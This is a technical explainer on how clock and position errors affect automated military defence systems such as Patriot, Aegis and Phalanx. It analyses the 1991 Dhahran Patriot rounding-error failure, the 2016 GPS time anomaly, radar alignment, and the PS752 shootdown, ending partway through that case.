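# Time and location errors in automated military defence systems: causes and controls

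## How an automated defence system decides where and when to act

An automated military defence system combines sensors, computers and weapons to stop attacks that arrive too fast for people to work out a response by hand. The threat may be a ballistic missile, a cruise missile, an aircraft, a drone or a fast boat. The countermeasure used to stop it is usually an interceptor missile or gunfire, though ships also carry jammers and decoys. To use any of these, the computer needs the correct time and the correct positions of the threat, the system itself and everyone nearby who should not be harmed. A slightly slow clock or a radar slightly misaligned with north can make the system miss the threat, fire at empty air or hit its own side, and the operator's screen may still look normal.

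Public documents describe three American systems unusually well. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, lists 18 countries that operate it. Its basic unit is the battery, which at the time of the 1991 Gulf War had one ground radar, a control station, eight launchers and a communications group, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Its radar can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, used against threats that have got past a ship's other defences. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute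 against missiles and aircraft and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing.

### The steps of one engagement

An engagement is one attempt to stop one threat. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) sorts the equipment a warship uses in an engagement into three groups: detect, control and engage. Errors are easier to find if the engagement is divided into nine steps: detect, locate, track, predict, identify, authorise, fire, guide and stop. The steps overlap, and the computer repeats the early ones many times before the late ones begin.

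A radar detects an object by sending out pulses of radio waves and picking up the reflection. The computer calculates the distance from the delay. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an echo that returns after 333 millionths has made a round trip of about 100 km, and the object is 50 km away. The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing and angle of elevation. To turn these measurements into a point on a map, the computer also needs three items that the echo doesn't contain: the radar's own position, its alignment (correct settings for level and north) and a time tag, which records when the radar took the measurement.

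A plot is a single located echo. A series of plots that belong together makes a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position and velocity. Bath uses "track" more broadly, for everything the system holds about an object, including its type and whether it is friendly, and writes that each track should correspond to one physical object. Engineers call a track that does not a false track. Association means deciding which track a new measurement belongs to. To narrow the options, the computer uses a range gate, the slice of distance where the next echo should come from, which it calculates from the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. It discards echoes from outside the gate. This removes a great deal of clutter, but if the prediction is wrong enough, the computer also discards the echo of the object it is tracking.

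A countermeasure takes time to reach a threat, so the system must predict the intercept point, the place and moment at which the two should meet. Scud ballistic missiles, the type Iraq fired in 1991, fly at about 3,750 miles an hour (nearly 1,700 metres a second), according to the GAO. If an interceptor needs ten seconds to reach the intercept point, that point is about 17 km further along the missile's path than its position at the last radar echo, and no sensor has measured that part of the path.

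At this point the system has estimated an object's position and course, but it still has to **identify** the object. To identify aircraft, armed forces use IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The method dates from the early years of radar, and its present frequencies are also used for civil air traffic control. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) explains that a question-and-answer system can identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a broken transponder. The system therefore also considers speed, course, position and radio emissions, along with reports received over a data link, a radio network (such as Link 16) through which units share tracks and their own positions. Bath notes that networks may deliver data with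 different delays, constant errors and gaps.

To **authorise** an engagement, an operator or the system compares the track with rules that commanders and designers set beforehand. Some of these rules are programmed into the computer, and the Navy calls them doctrine. Others are rules of engagement, which tell people how to act on imperfect knowledge, in particular whether to presume an ambiguous object friendly or hostile until proven otherwise. An operator or the system must also check that a weapon can reach the target in time.

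Before the system can **fire** a missile, it must give the missile the same time and coordinate frames as the ship. If the frames disagree, accurate data from the ship will be wrong when the missile uses it. How the system will **guide** the missile depends on the missile's type. The missile may steer itself from the start, receive updated target data by radio, or receive direct steering commands, and near the end of its flight it usually homes with its own seeker. A gun's shells get no guidance after they leave the barrel. The last step is to **stop**. Phalanx automatically assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The decision cycle in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) shows that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so an error noticed after launch may still be correctable for a few seconds.

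### What the operating modes change

In nearly every mode, the system detects, locates and tracks objects and predicts their movement, because people could not do the calculations in time. On Aegis, operators select the weapon while the computer calculates timing, intercept points and firing parameters, according to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025). The modes differ mainly in whether a person or the system identifies the object and gives permission to fire. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the functions of Patriot and Aegis, and Phalanx can be described in the same terms.

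| System | A person identifies the object | The computer picks out the threat, a person fires | The computer fires unless a person stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (missile battery) | Manual identification mode | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Automatic engagement mode |
| Aegis (shipboard system) | Manual identification | "Auto SM" doctrine | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Phalanx (rapid-fire gun) | No separate mode | Manual mode | Automatic mode |

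The names do not carry over from one system to another. Phalanx in "manual" still searches, tracks and recommends when to fire, and the operator only releases the shot, which on Patriot would count as semi-automatic. Patriot also has separate settings for identification and for engagement. A crew can thus approve every launch by hand while relying on an identity that the computer assigned, so anyone assessing such a system has to ask about both settings. (People often describe a person who must approve each shot as "in the loop" and one who can only intervene as "on the loop".)

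The argument for the automatic modes is that incoming missiles leave little time to respond. Slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four minutes for its Al Samoud, and a defending radar has the missile in view for only part of its flight.

Newer machine-learning software has so far gone mainly into the early steps. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026) reports on a handbook from the US military's counter-drone task force that describes AI as a tool for sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies, while people decide what to engage. That division is sensible for drones near civilians. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx work differently in their automatic modes, which for decades have been able to fire according to fixed, hand-written rules.

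### Three formulas for the size of an error

Simple arithmetic covers most of what a wrong clock or a wrong position does to a track.

The error in a target's calculated position equals its speed multiplied by the time error. If a time tag is wrong by 10 milliseconds and the target flies at 1,700 metres a second, the calculated position is wrong by 1,700 × 0.010 = 17 metres along the target's path. For an airliner at 250 metres a second, the same time error gives a position error of 2.5 metres. If the clock drifts, the error also grows the longer the system runs, which caused a Patriot battery to fail in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

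The sideways error in an object's measured position is approximately its range multiplied by the angle error in radians. A radian is about 57.3 degrees. If a radar's setting for north is off by a tenth of a degree, or 0.00175 radians, an object 50 km away appears about 87 metres to one side of its true position. At 5 km the shift is under 9 metres. The approximation is accurate to one part in a thousand for angle errors of up to about three degrees, which is far more than a working system should ever have.

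The system calculates a target's position by adding the distance and direction measured by the radar to the radar's recorded position, so an error in the recorded position shifts every track by the same amount. If the record is 40 metres too far east and 30 metres too far north, every track is wrong by 50 metres in that same direction, whatever the target's distance or speed. Within one battery, the error largely cancels if the radar and launchers share the same wrong origin, but it does harm once the target's position is passed to another unit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) describes a similar problem in the Second World War, when misplaced artillery fire often came from an observer who reported the target correctly relative to himself but gave his own position wrongly.

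The errors behave differently, which helps in tracing them. Checking against a landmark at a known location will reveal a wrong starting position or a wrong north reference, and comparing a near landmark with a distant one will show which of the two is wrong. A clock error will never show up in these checks because landmarks don't move.

The errors can also add up. When a target crosses the line of sight and all three errors point the same way, the figures above total 17 + 87 + 50 = 154 metres. Designers limit the total with an error budget, which in Bath's account sets the largest error that each function can tolerate and allots a share to every contributor. If the interceptor's seeker can find its target anywhere within 200 metres of the intercept point, an error of 154 metres is within the limit. A radar misaligned by a whole degree would by itself cause an error about four times the limit.

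### One cause, several outcomes

An engagement can go wrong in three ways that matter to people nearby. The system can miss the threat, either because it never forms a usable track or because it acts too late. It can send the countermeasure to the wrong place, where it hits nothing but its debris still falls to the ground. Or it can hit the wrong object, such as an airliner or an aircraft from its own side (friendly fire).

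The technical causes fall into three classes. In a software fault, the program does something its designers did not intend. In a sensor or input error, the program runs properly but uses a bad measurement or a position that someone typed in wrongly. A model error is harder to see because the program and data are both correct, but the system relies on a false assumption about the world, such as that a target will keep a constant speed.

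Knowing the cause of an error is not enough to predict its outcome. For example, a software fault may put one computer's clock half a second out of step with the others. A ballistic missile at 1,700 metres a second travels 850 metres in that time. If the range gate is narrower than this, the computer discards the echo and misses the threat. If the gate is wide enough to keep the track, the intercept point may still be 850 metres off, and the interceptor flies to the wrong place. If the same clock stamps the position report of a friendly aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, the reported position is 125 metres from the aircraft, and the system can attach the "friend" label to an unidentified aircraft flying 100 metres away. A misaligned radar can cause all three outcomes in much the same way.

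An automated defence system can also act at the wrong time or place, or fail to act, because its assumptions about targets are wrong. Aegis has a function that automatically removes tracks from the display when they meet set criteria for clutter such as weather, and a real threat that met those criteria would also be removed. If a system assumes that a target's speed is steady, it sends the interceptor to the wrong place when the target slows down. A rule that identifies missiles by a certain speed and angle of descent will eventually mistake an aircraft for a missile.

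Most of these errors lead to a shot only if a person acts on them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that very few friendly-fire incidents came from mechanical malfunction alone, and that in almost all of them somebody made a deliberate but mistaken decision. Its review covered ground combat as well as air defence, so the proportion may not hold for a system in automatic mode. It also argues that correct information at any one step leading up to an incident can prevent it. Different safety measures can therefore prevent the same incidents, which complicates comparisons between them. The makers of a better IFF set and the makers of a better position-sharing network might each claim to prevent 75 per cent of incidents, and both could be right, since they would largely be preventing the same ones.

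### Wrong shots against missed threats

Any control on firing can block a correct shot or allow a wrong one, and making it stricter reduces the second error but increases the first. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this trade-off with a curve. As measures against friendly fire become stricter, losses from friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere in the middle. The curve is a sketch without data, so it can't be used to determine how strict the measures should be.

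The threshold for firing depends on the losses from the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *M* the loss if a hostile object gets through, and *W* the loss from a wrong shot. Assume, as a simplification, that a shot always hits and that a threat left alone always does its damage. Firing then has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). The MIT slides put the deaths from a missile let through in the thousands and those from shooting down a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. With losses of 1,000 and 10 deaths, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so firing can have the lower expected loss even when the object is almost certainly friendly. If the aircraft carries 300 passengers and the threatened ship 300 sailors, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

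There are good reasons to distrust the 1 per cent figure. A count of deaths leaves out the friction that friendly fire causes between allies and its psychological effect on surviving troops. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some military analysts believe this psychological effect may be greater than the direct losses. The probability also depends on whose aircraft are in the sky. Where one side has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably one of its own, so failure to answer an IFF question is weak evidence that it is hostile.

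Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence, from a correct clock, a properly aligned radar or a second independent sensor, can reduce both. But collecting evidence takes time, and a Scud gets 1.7 km closer every second.

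## Keeping the system's clock accurate

A timing error of about a third of a second kept a Patriot battery from engaging a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The missile hit a US Army barracks and, according to Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error* (2016), killed 28 soldiers and injured 98. Alpha Battery, one of six batteries defending Dhahran's airfields and seaports, covered the air base. It was switched on, and its crew expected the missile because a unit further forward had tracked it passing. But the missile never appeared on the crew's screens, and the battery did not fire.

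### How the range gate moved off the target

GAO's investigators studied the program code and traced the failure to the range gate, the area where a missile's next echo should appear. Patriot's radar first searched with its whole beam. If an echo had the characteristics of a Scud, the computer set a range gate for the next one. A second echo inside the gate confirmed the missile, and the computer kept tracking it with the same calculation. If no second echo appeared there, the computer treated the first as a false alarm. Alpha Battery's radar detected the Scud, but the computer then placed the gate hundreds of metres away from it.

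Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and they expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews kept their batteries in fixed positions and ran them for days, against missiles two and a half times as fast. The longer running times and faster targets both increased the error caused by the software flaw.

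The system's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. It stored the count as a whole number, so after 100 hours it stood at 3,600,000, which was correct. The tracking program needed seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary arithmetic cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal arithmetic cannot express a third. The digits run 0.000110011001100… and never end. Patriot's registers (the computer's small, fast stores for numbers in use) held 24 binary digits, and the program kept 23 digits after the point and cut off the rest:

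- stored value of 0.1: 838,860 / 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046…
- error per tick: about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds
- error after 100 hours: 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 3,600,000 = 0.343 seconds

A GAO report includes a table of the resulting shifts in the range gate. The last column here gives the shifts for the Scud speed stated in the report's text (1,676 metres a second).

| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
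|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The shifts GAO reports imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO does not explain the difference, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Measurements from Israel showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours. Because the shift is proportional to running time, it reaches 50 per cent after 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for five times as long.

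Rounding up the last stored digit, instead of dropping the digits after it, would have reduced the error per tick to a quarter of its size. The gate would then have stayed usable for about 80 hours, which is much longer but not long enough to prevent Alpha Battery's failure.

### Why half a correction was worse than none

To place the range gate, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, so how long it has been running shouldn't matter. If both pulse times are too small by the same tiny proportion, the error almost vanishes when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) why the running time mattered anyway.

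Skeel, a computer scientist, found that the program contained two ways of converting the clock's time. The original software was 20 years old. When programmers adapted it to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way.

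Take two detections exactly one second apart, after 100 hours of running:

| Earlier detection | Later detection | Calculated interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Old routine: 359,999.6567 | Old routine: 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| New routine: 360,000.0000 | New routine: 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Old routine: 359,999.6567 | New routine: 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

If the computer had used the old routine throughout, the position error would have been under two millimetres. Because it used a mixture of the two routines, it calculated the Scud's movement over an extra third of a second and placed the gate too far along the missile's path. Testing either routine alone would have shown nothing wrong with the interval.

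Skeel cites only "further inquiries" for this part of his account, and GAO does not mention a second routine. Skeel's explanation is still better, because GAO does not explain why the error did not cancel. Saǧlam links the incomplete change to the attempt to repair the range gate, but Skeel includes it among the changes for ballistic missiles, and the Israeli measurements suggest that the fault existed before the repair began.

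### The two weeks before the attack

The Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials confirmed that the system was losing accuracy, wrote a software change to compensate and released it on 16 February. But they considered the Israeli experience unusual, because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They also did not use the data to do the one-line calculation of when the system would become useless.

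On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was coming. The message did not define "very long", so a crew could not tell whether the limit was ten hours or ten days. Officials told GAO that they had not given more detail because they presumed no one would run a battery long enough to lose targets. Alpha Battery's last run began 100 hours before the attack, on about the day of that message or slightly earlier, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have come in time.

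Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken each battery offline for at most four and a half minutes, or 0.3 per cent of its operating time, and kept the shift below about 20 per cent. The six batteries at Dhahran could have taken turns restarting.

According to Saǧlam, the cassettes carrying the new software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority, reached Riyadh on the 24th and arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Installing the software would have shut the battery down for another one to two hours, so the restart was also less disruptive.

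Another weakness was that Patriot had no built-in data recorder. The US Army owned 14 portable recorders for the 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel, but American commanders chose not to use them because they believed a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. This belief had some basis, since Saǧlam reports a malfunction immediately after someone plugged one in. Israeli commanders did use recorders and gave the data to the US Army.

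Alpha Battery had no recorder, so the figure of 687 metres is calculated from its running time, not measured. A correct clock would have allowed the battery to fire, but no one can say that it would have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all, and Saǧlam cites a separate GAO finding that there was strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of the engagements in the war.

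### Controls on timekeeping, and what each would have caught

The most thorough repair is to subtract the two whole-number clock readings first and then convert the difference to seconds. For example, readings of 3,600,000 and 3,600,010 differ by exactly 10 ticks. Even with Patriot's imprecise value of 0.1, converting 10 ticks gives an error of less than a millionth of a second, however long the system has been running. This control would have prevented the failure even with both routines still in the program, because neither introduces much error when converting so few ticks.

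Saǧlam similarly proposes keeping time in tenths of a second throughout and converting the missile's velocity to match. He considers this probably the most effective of the three technical remedies he compares. But programmers have to alter the central tracking calculations, and in wartime they may have little time to check their work. Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the American Patriot crews in Israel, said that software changes that normally took two years had taken two weeks.

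Whole-number counters eventually run out of digits and return to zero. A 24-bit counter with ten ticks a second does so after about 19 days, and subtracting a reading taken before the reset from one taken after it gives the wrong elapsed time unless the program allows for the reset. GPS satellites transmit the week number in ten binary digits, so it also returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. NIST, the US standards institute, warned in a 2016 slide presentation that various older receivers had failed or would fail for this reason.

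**Wider number formats** reduce the error at its source. With 52 binary digits after the point, the error in 0.1 would add up to less than a billionth of a second in 100 hours. Saǧlam points out that the stored 0.1, the product of the multiplication and the final converted time all need the extra digits. If any of them stays narrow, the precision is lost again. Programmers also have to make the change everywhere, which they failed to do in the Patriot software. Using a modern computer does not remove the danger by itself. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so a time of around 360,000 seconds can change only in steps of 1/32 of a second, during which a Scud flies more than 50 metres.

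A run-time limit with an alarm is cruder, but it works even if nobody yet understands the fault. Saǧlam suggests a forced restart after 15 hours, with a warning two hours ahead so that the crew can choose a better time. After 15 hours the gate would have shifted by 37.5 per cent, and he would shorten the limit to 12 hours if tests showed that shifts of 30 to 50 per cent already harmed performance. Either limit would have kept Alpha Battery's gate on the target. However, a forced restart during an attack would leave a gap in the defence, so a persistent alarm and a restart schedule shared between batteries seem safer than a restart the crew cannot postpone.

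If the computer tags a measurement with its time of arrival, instead of the sensor tagging it with the time it was made, any delay in between becomes a time error. A delay of 50 milliseconds puts a Scud about 85 metres from its true position. The program can subtract a constant delay, but it can correct for one that varies with the computer's workload only if the sensor recorded the original time. Tagging at the sensor also lets the program recognise reports that arrive late or out of order. It would not have prevented the error at Alpha Battery, where the clock readings were correct until the program converted them.

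For the same reason, a comparison with an independent clock could have missed the Dhahran fault. The battery's counter was accurate, so checking it against an accurate watch would have shown no error. The check has to compare the converted time, which the tracking program uses. A program can also run both conversion routines on the same reading and raise an alarm if the results differ by more than a few milliseconds. At Dhahran, such a check set at five milliseconds would have raised the alarm after about an hour and a half.

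A system needs several clocks to guard against a fault in any one of them. Two clocks can reveal a disagreement, but a third is needed to suggest which is wrong. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Precise Time Department*, the American military's reference time comes from dozens of atomic clocks, which computers continuously compare, select and average. The clocks must also be independent, because servers that copy the same clock will show the same time even when it is wrong. On 6 December 2025, a single caesium clock that supplied all the internet time servers at one NIST site jumped by about 10 milliseconds (NIST, 2025). One server suspended its service after detecting a fault, which is the right response when a device's time is no longer reliable.

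After Dhahran, the Army ran an endurance test to make sure that long running times caused no other difficulties. A run of a day or more with simulated Scuds would have exposed the fault before the war, provided that the testers ran the battery for as long as crews did in the field. They could also have reproduced the arithmetic of the hundredth hour without waiting, by starting the counter at 3,600,000. A real long run is still worthwhile because it also finds faults that build up in other ways, such as memory that slowly fills.

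### When the shared time is wrong

A battery working alone needs only a clock that measures intervals correctly. Units that exchange tracks also need their clocks to show the same time, and many of them get it from GPS. This protects them from the slow drift of their own clocks, but it exposes all of them to any error in GPS time. Such an error occurred on 25 and 26 January 2016.

GPS satellites keep their own continuous time scale, which began in January 1980. Clocks on the ground usually show Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which occasionally gains a leap second. The satellites therefore transmit the numbers that a receiver needs to convert one into the other. In simplified form:

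UTC offset = leap seconds + *A*₀ + *A*₁ × (time now − reference time)

*A*₀ is a small constant correction, normally a few billionths of a second, and *A*₁ is the rate at which the correction changes. On the night of 25 January some satellites began transmitting an *A*₀ of −13.7 microseconds and a reference time in May 2014. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues found in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that 15 satellites eventually carried the faulty data, one of them for 13.5 hours. Receivers that applied the whole formula were wrong by 13.0 microseconds, and those that ignored the rate were wrong by 13.7.

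Ground measurements confirm the size of the January 2016 GPS time error. Three of the four GPS receivers at a Finnish radio observatory jumped by 13.0 microseconds (Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues, *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016*, 2016). NIST researchers put the error at about 13 microseconds in many thousands of GPS-controlled clocks (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*, 2017).

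As at Dhahran, the error came from multiplying a tiny rate by a very long time. According to Curry's *SVN 23* (2016), the ground software took its reference week from the oldest satellite in the fleet. Operators had just retired that satellite without removing it from the software's list, so the software fell back on the first week of GPS time and multiplied the transmitted rate, *A*₁ = 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴, by 36 years. This gives about 14 microseconds, close to but not exactly 13.7, and Curry asks whether anyone can derive the exact figure.

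#### What 13 microseconds can disturb

Kovach and colleagues found that the error did not affect GPS positions. Receivers calculate positions in GPS time, without the conversion. The BBC's *UK radio disturbance caused by satellite network bug* reported that some positions would have been wrong by nearly 4 km, the distance light travels in 13 microseconds. That figure would have been correct if the error had been in the ranging signals.

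Equipment that needed UTC to the microsecond did suffer. Digital radio transmitters in Britain lost synchronisation and interfered with one another. Curry, whose company supports timing equipment, counted nearly 2,000 alarms in one British telephone network and nearly 2,500 in a global one. The US Air Force stated on 27 January that it had received no reports of trouble with GPS-aided munitions. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the statement came only one day after the event.

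The effect of this error on a defence system would depend on what the system uses the time for. A Scud moves about 2 centimetres in 13 microseconds, so the error doesn't matter for the time tag on an ordinary radar track. But if a network locates an object by comparing when a radio signal reaches receivers in different places, the same error can shift its distance measurements by kilometres. Anyone assessing a system should therefore ask for the permitted time error of each function, because a clock described only as "accurate" could be accurate to milliseconds or to nanoseconds.

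#### Checking the time before using it

A simple input check would have rejected the faulty data. A UTC correction is normally valid for six days, and its reference time should be about 70 hours in the future when a satellite first transmits it, so a reference time almost two years in the past is an obvious error. Receivers that checked the dates rejected the data and kept correct time, and every user on Earth could always receive at least one correct set from another satellite. Kovach and colleagues recommend choosing the set with the latest reference time within the next 72 hours. They acknowledge that this doesn't protect against a wrong correction with a plausible date, so the receiver still needs something to compare the result with.

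The Finnish observatory had such a comparison, but had set it up to detect faults in its hydrogen masers, which are very stable atomic clocks, by checking them against GPS. The programmers had assumed that GPS would be right, so when the alarm went off, the message wrongly identified a maser as the source. The check also used only one of the observatory's four GPS receivers, so it missed the first jump, which occurred in another. Staff found the true cause by looking at all the clocks together. Afterwards they extended the check to all four receivers, with an alarm for any difference above one microsecond.

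GPS operators had no alarm and learned of the problem from users. Curry's company logged its first alarm at 00:21 UTC. The Air Force confirmed a timing problem at 07:49 and resolved it at 13:10. A military unit has to be able to manage for that long without help.

### Holdover and the new military clocks

In holdover, a local clock keeps time by itself while the outside reference is missing or suspect. This worked in 2016 for organisations that had paid for it. Curry lists a mobile network with rubidium clocks and backup feeds that was unharmed, and a private network with a caesium clock as backup. In the global telephone network, about 40 pieces of equipment went into holdover because they had no other input. When the reference is faulty, holdover helps only if the equipment first rejects the bad signal. Otherwise, the local clock copies the fault.

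How long holdover remains useful depends on the clock's rate error and the accuracy required. A clock that runs fast by one part in a billion gains 86 microseconds a day. In a radar tracking a Scud, that drift would take almost a week to cause a position error of one metre. In a network whose clocks must agree to within 10 nanoseconds, it would exceed the limit in 10 seconds.

Keeping a clock accurate also depends on its power supply. NIST's site in Boulder, Colorado, lost mains power in December 2025, and a backup generator failed after running for two days. Batteries kept all the clocks running for about the next two hours, according to NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale*. The time signal stayed accurate to within 5 microseconds, and staff later realigned it to within a few nanoseconds with a backup time scale, according to NIST's *Final update on Dec.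 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025).

Armed forces now want holdover that lasts for weeks, because opponents can interfere with satellite signals. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has developed optical clocks, which use laser light to keep time more precisely than the clocks GPS uses. DARPA's *ROCkN enables GPS-free operations* (2026) describes a model the size of a shoebox that can stay accurate to within a nanosecond for up to two weeks, equivalent to a rate error of about one part in 10¹⁵. Another, the size of a washing machine, is meant to serve a regional network for more than six months. The clocks are still prototypes, but they have flown on aircraft and spent three weeks on a naval ship in the Pacific. A factory should open by mid-2027 and deliver production units within a year after that, according to DARPA's *It's about time for quantum manufacturing* (2026).

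A British trial in 2026 came closer to the daily work of air defence. The Royal Navy and the manufacturer Saab connected Giraffe 1X radars to cold-atom clocks made by Aquark. The radar network maintained a coherent air picture without satellite time, according to Inside GNSS's *Saab, Royal Navy Demonstrate Radar Network Synchronization Without GNSS Timing* (2026). The team also simulated interference and deliberately misaligned the time tags, and the radar operators could see the effects, as Marine Technology News' *Royal Navy Trials Quantum Clock* (2026) reports. Such tests are valuable because they show crews what a timing fault looks like on their own screens. However, Marine Technology News gives no figures for track accuracy, and operators in a trial know that something is likely to go wrong.

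Britain's defence laboratory plans another trial in 2027 and wants quantum navigation systems, including atomic clocks, on an aircraft by 2030 (Dstl's *Trial speeds up next generation of atomic clocks*). In November 2026 the British government also asked industry about timing and positioning systems that work when satellite signals are poor. The systems would have to meet demanding performance criteria, according to RNTF's *RFI* (2026), a notice from a foundation that promotes backups for GPS.

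Better clocks address the loss of shared time, but they will not prevent software errors like the one at Dhahran, where the clock was right. They also help only if someone orders them. Harvard's Belfer Center found that several American programmes for uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles do not require a design for navigation and timing without GPS, and leave each project to make its own assumptions.

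## Setting the system's position and direction correctly

The computer uses the radar's recorded position, level and north alignment to calculate every track, so an error in any of them affects every track until somebody checks the settings.

### How a radar finds its position, level and north

Most mobile units take their position from a satellite receiver, which is normally accurate to within a few metres. At fixed sites, surveyors measure the position from a marker with known coordinates, and the crew types the result into the computer. The larger errors come from people handling the numbers. A crew can swap two digits, or correctly copy coordinates from a map that uses a different reference system from GPS. Such a mismatch can put the radar's recorded position more than a hundred metres from its true one.

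The crew measures the tilt of the base with a spirit level or an electronic sensor and adjusts the base until it is level. If the base still leans, the radar beam points too high on one side and too low on the other. Compton (1977), in *Special Evaluation for Pedestal-Level Stability of Height-Finder Radars on Temperate Towers*, calculated that a tilt of one mil, about a thousandth of a radian, causes a height error of up to 1,216 feet (371 metres) at 200 nautical miles. The error is zero along the axis of the tilt, so two aircraft at the same height and distance but in different directions can appear at different heights.

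Compton wrote for a US Air Force squadron that had found radars whose tilt changed with the time of day. The radars stood on steel towers with exposed legs, and the sun warmed and lengthened the legs on one side. At Point Arena in California, the tilt at noon on 1 February 1977 was 1.1 mils from peak to peak, nearly three times the permitted 0.4. Test teams normally checked the level only once, and both the check and the test flights took place in the daytime, so they rarely noticed a change. When engineers in Florida had a similar problem in 1970, they blamed the tide. Later investigators therefore looked for moving foundations at other sites and found none.

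North is harder to set than position or level. A magnetic compass is cheap, but the steel of a vehicle disturbs it, and magnetic north differs from true north by several degrees in many places. A gyrocompass finds true north by sensing the Earth's rotation, but the vehicle has to stand still for several minutes. Two satellite antennas on a vehicle give the direction of the line between them. If they are two metres apart and the measurement has a sideways error of one centimetre, the direction is wrong by about 0.3 degrees. The crew can also aim at a landmark whose direction they know from a map. Once a unit has found north, an inertial navigation system can keep track of it as the vehicle moves by measuring every turn, as long as the power stays on.

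Grid north on a map can differ from true north because grid lines run parallel, while true meridians converge towards the poles. At latitude 50°, the difference can be 2.3° at the edge of a standard map zone. If a crew there confuses the two when entering the system's direction, the system will place an object 100 km away about 4 km from its true position.

### How a wrong north changes the picture

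If north is wrong by an angle *θ*, the whole picture turns around the radar by that angle. An object at distance *R* moves along a circle, and the straight line from its true position to its displayed one is:

shift = 2*R* sin(*θ*/2)

- 0.1° at 100 km: 2 × 100,000 × sin(0.05°) = 175 metres
- 105° at 10 km: 2 × 10 × sin(52.5°) = 15.9 km

For small angles this gives nearly the same result as multiplying distance by angle, but for 105° the multiplication gives 18.3 km, which is too large.

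If the system's direction is set incorrectly, every object's displayed position and course turn by the same angle. An airliner leaving an airport can then look like an aircraft arriving from a hostile border. The display still looks normal because distances, speeds and heights stay correct and the tracks keep their spacing.

An error in the north reference, like an error in position, largely cancels out if the radar and launcher share it, as they do on a single vehicle. The missile still flies towards the real object, but people or software may misidentify the object if they use its direction to decide what it is. If the launcher has its own north reference, the missile can also go to the wrong place.

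### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at an American base in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on high alert. The unit was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries both radar and missiles and can hit targets up to about 12 km away.

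Iran's explanation for the shootdown of Flight PS752 begins with an air defence unit whose north was set incorrectly. *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, put the error at 107°. The final report, *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021), by the country's accident investigation board, put it at 105°. The board stated that the crew moved the vehicle about 100 metres at 04:54 and did not realign it properly. The unit then stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off.

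| | True | With 105° added | With 107° added | Iran's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the airliner from the unit | 143° | 248° | 250° | 250° |
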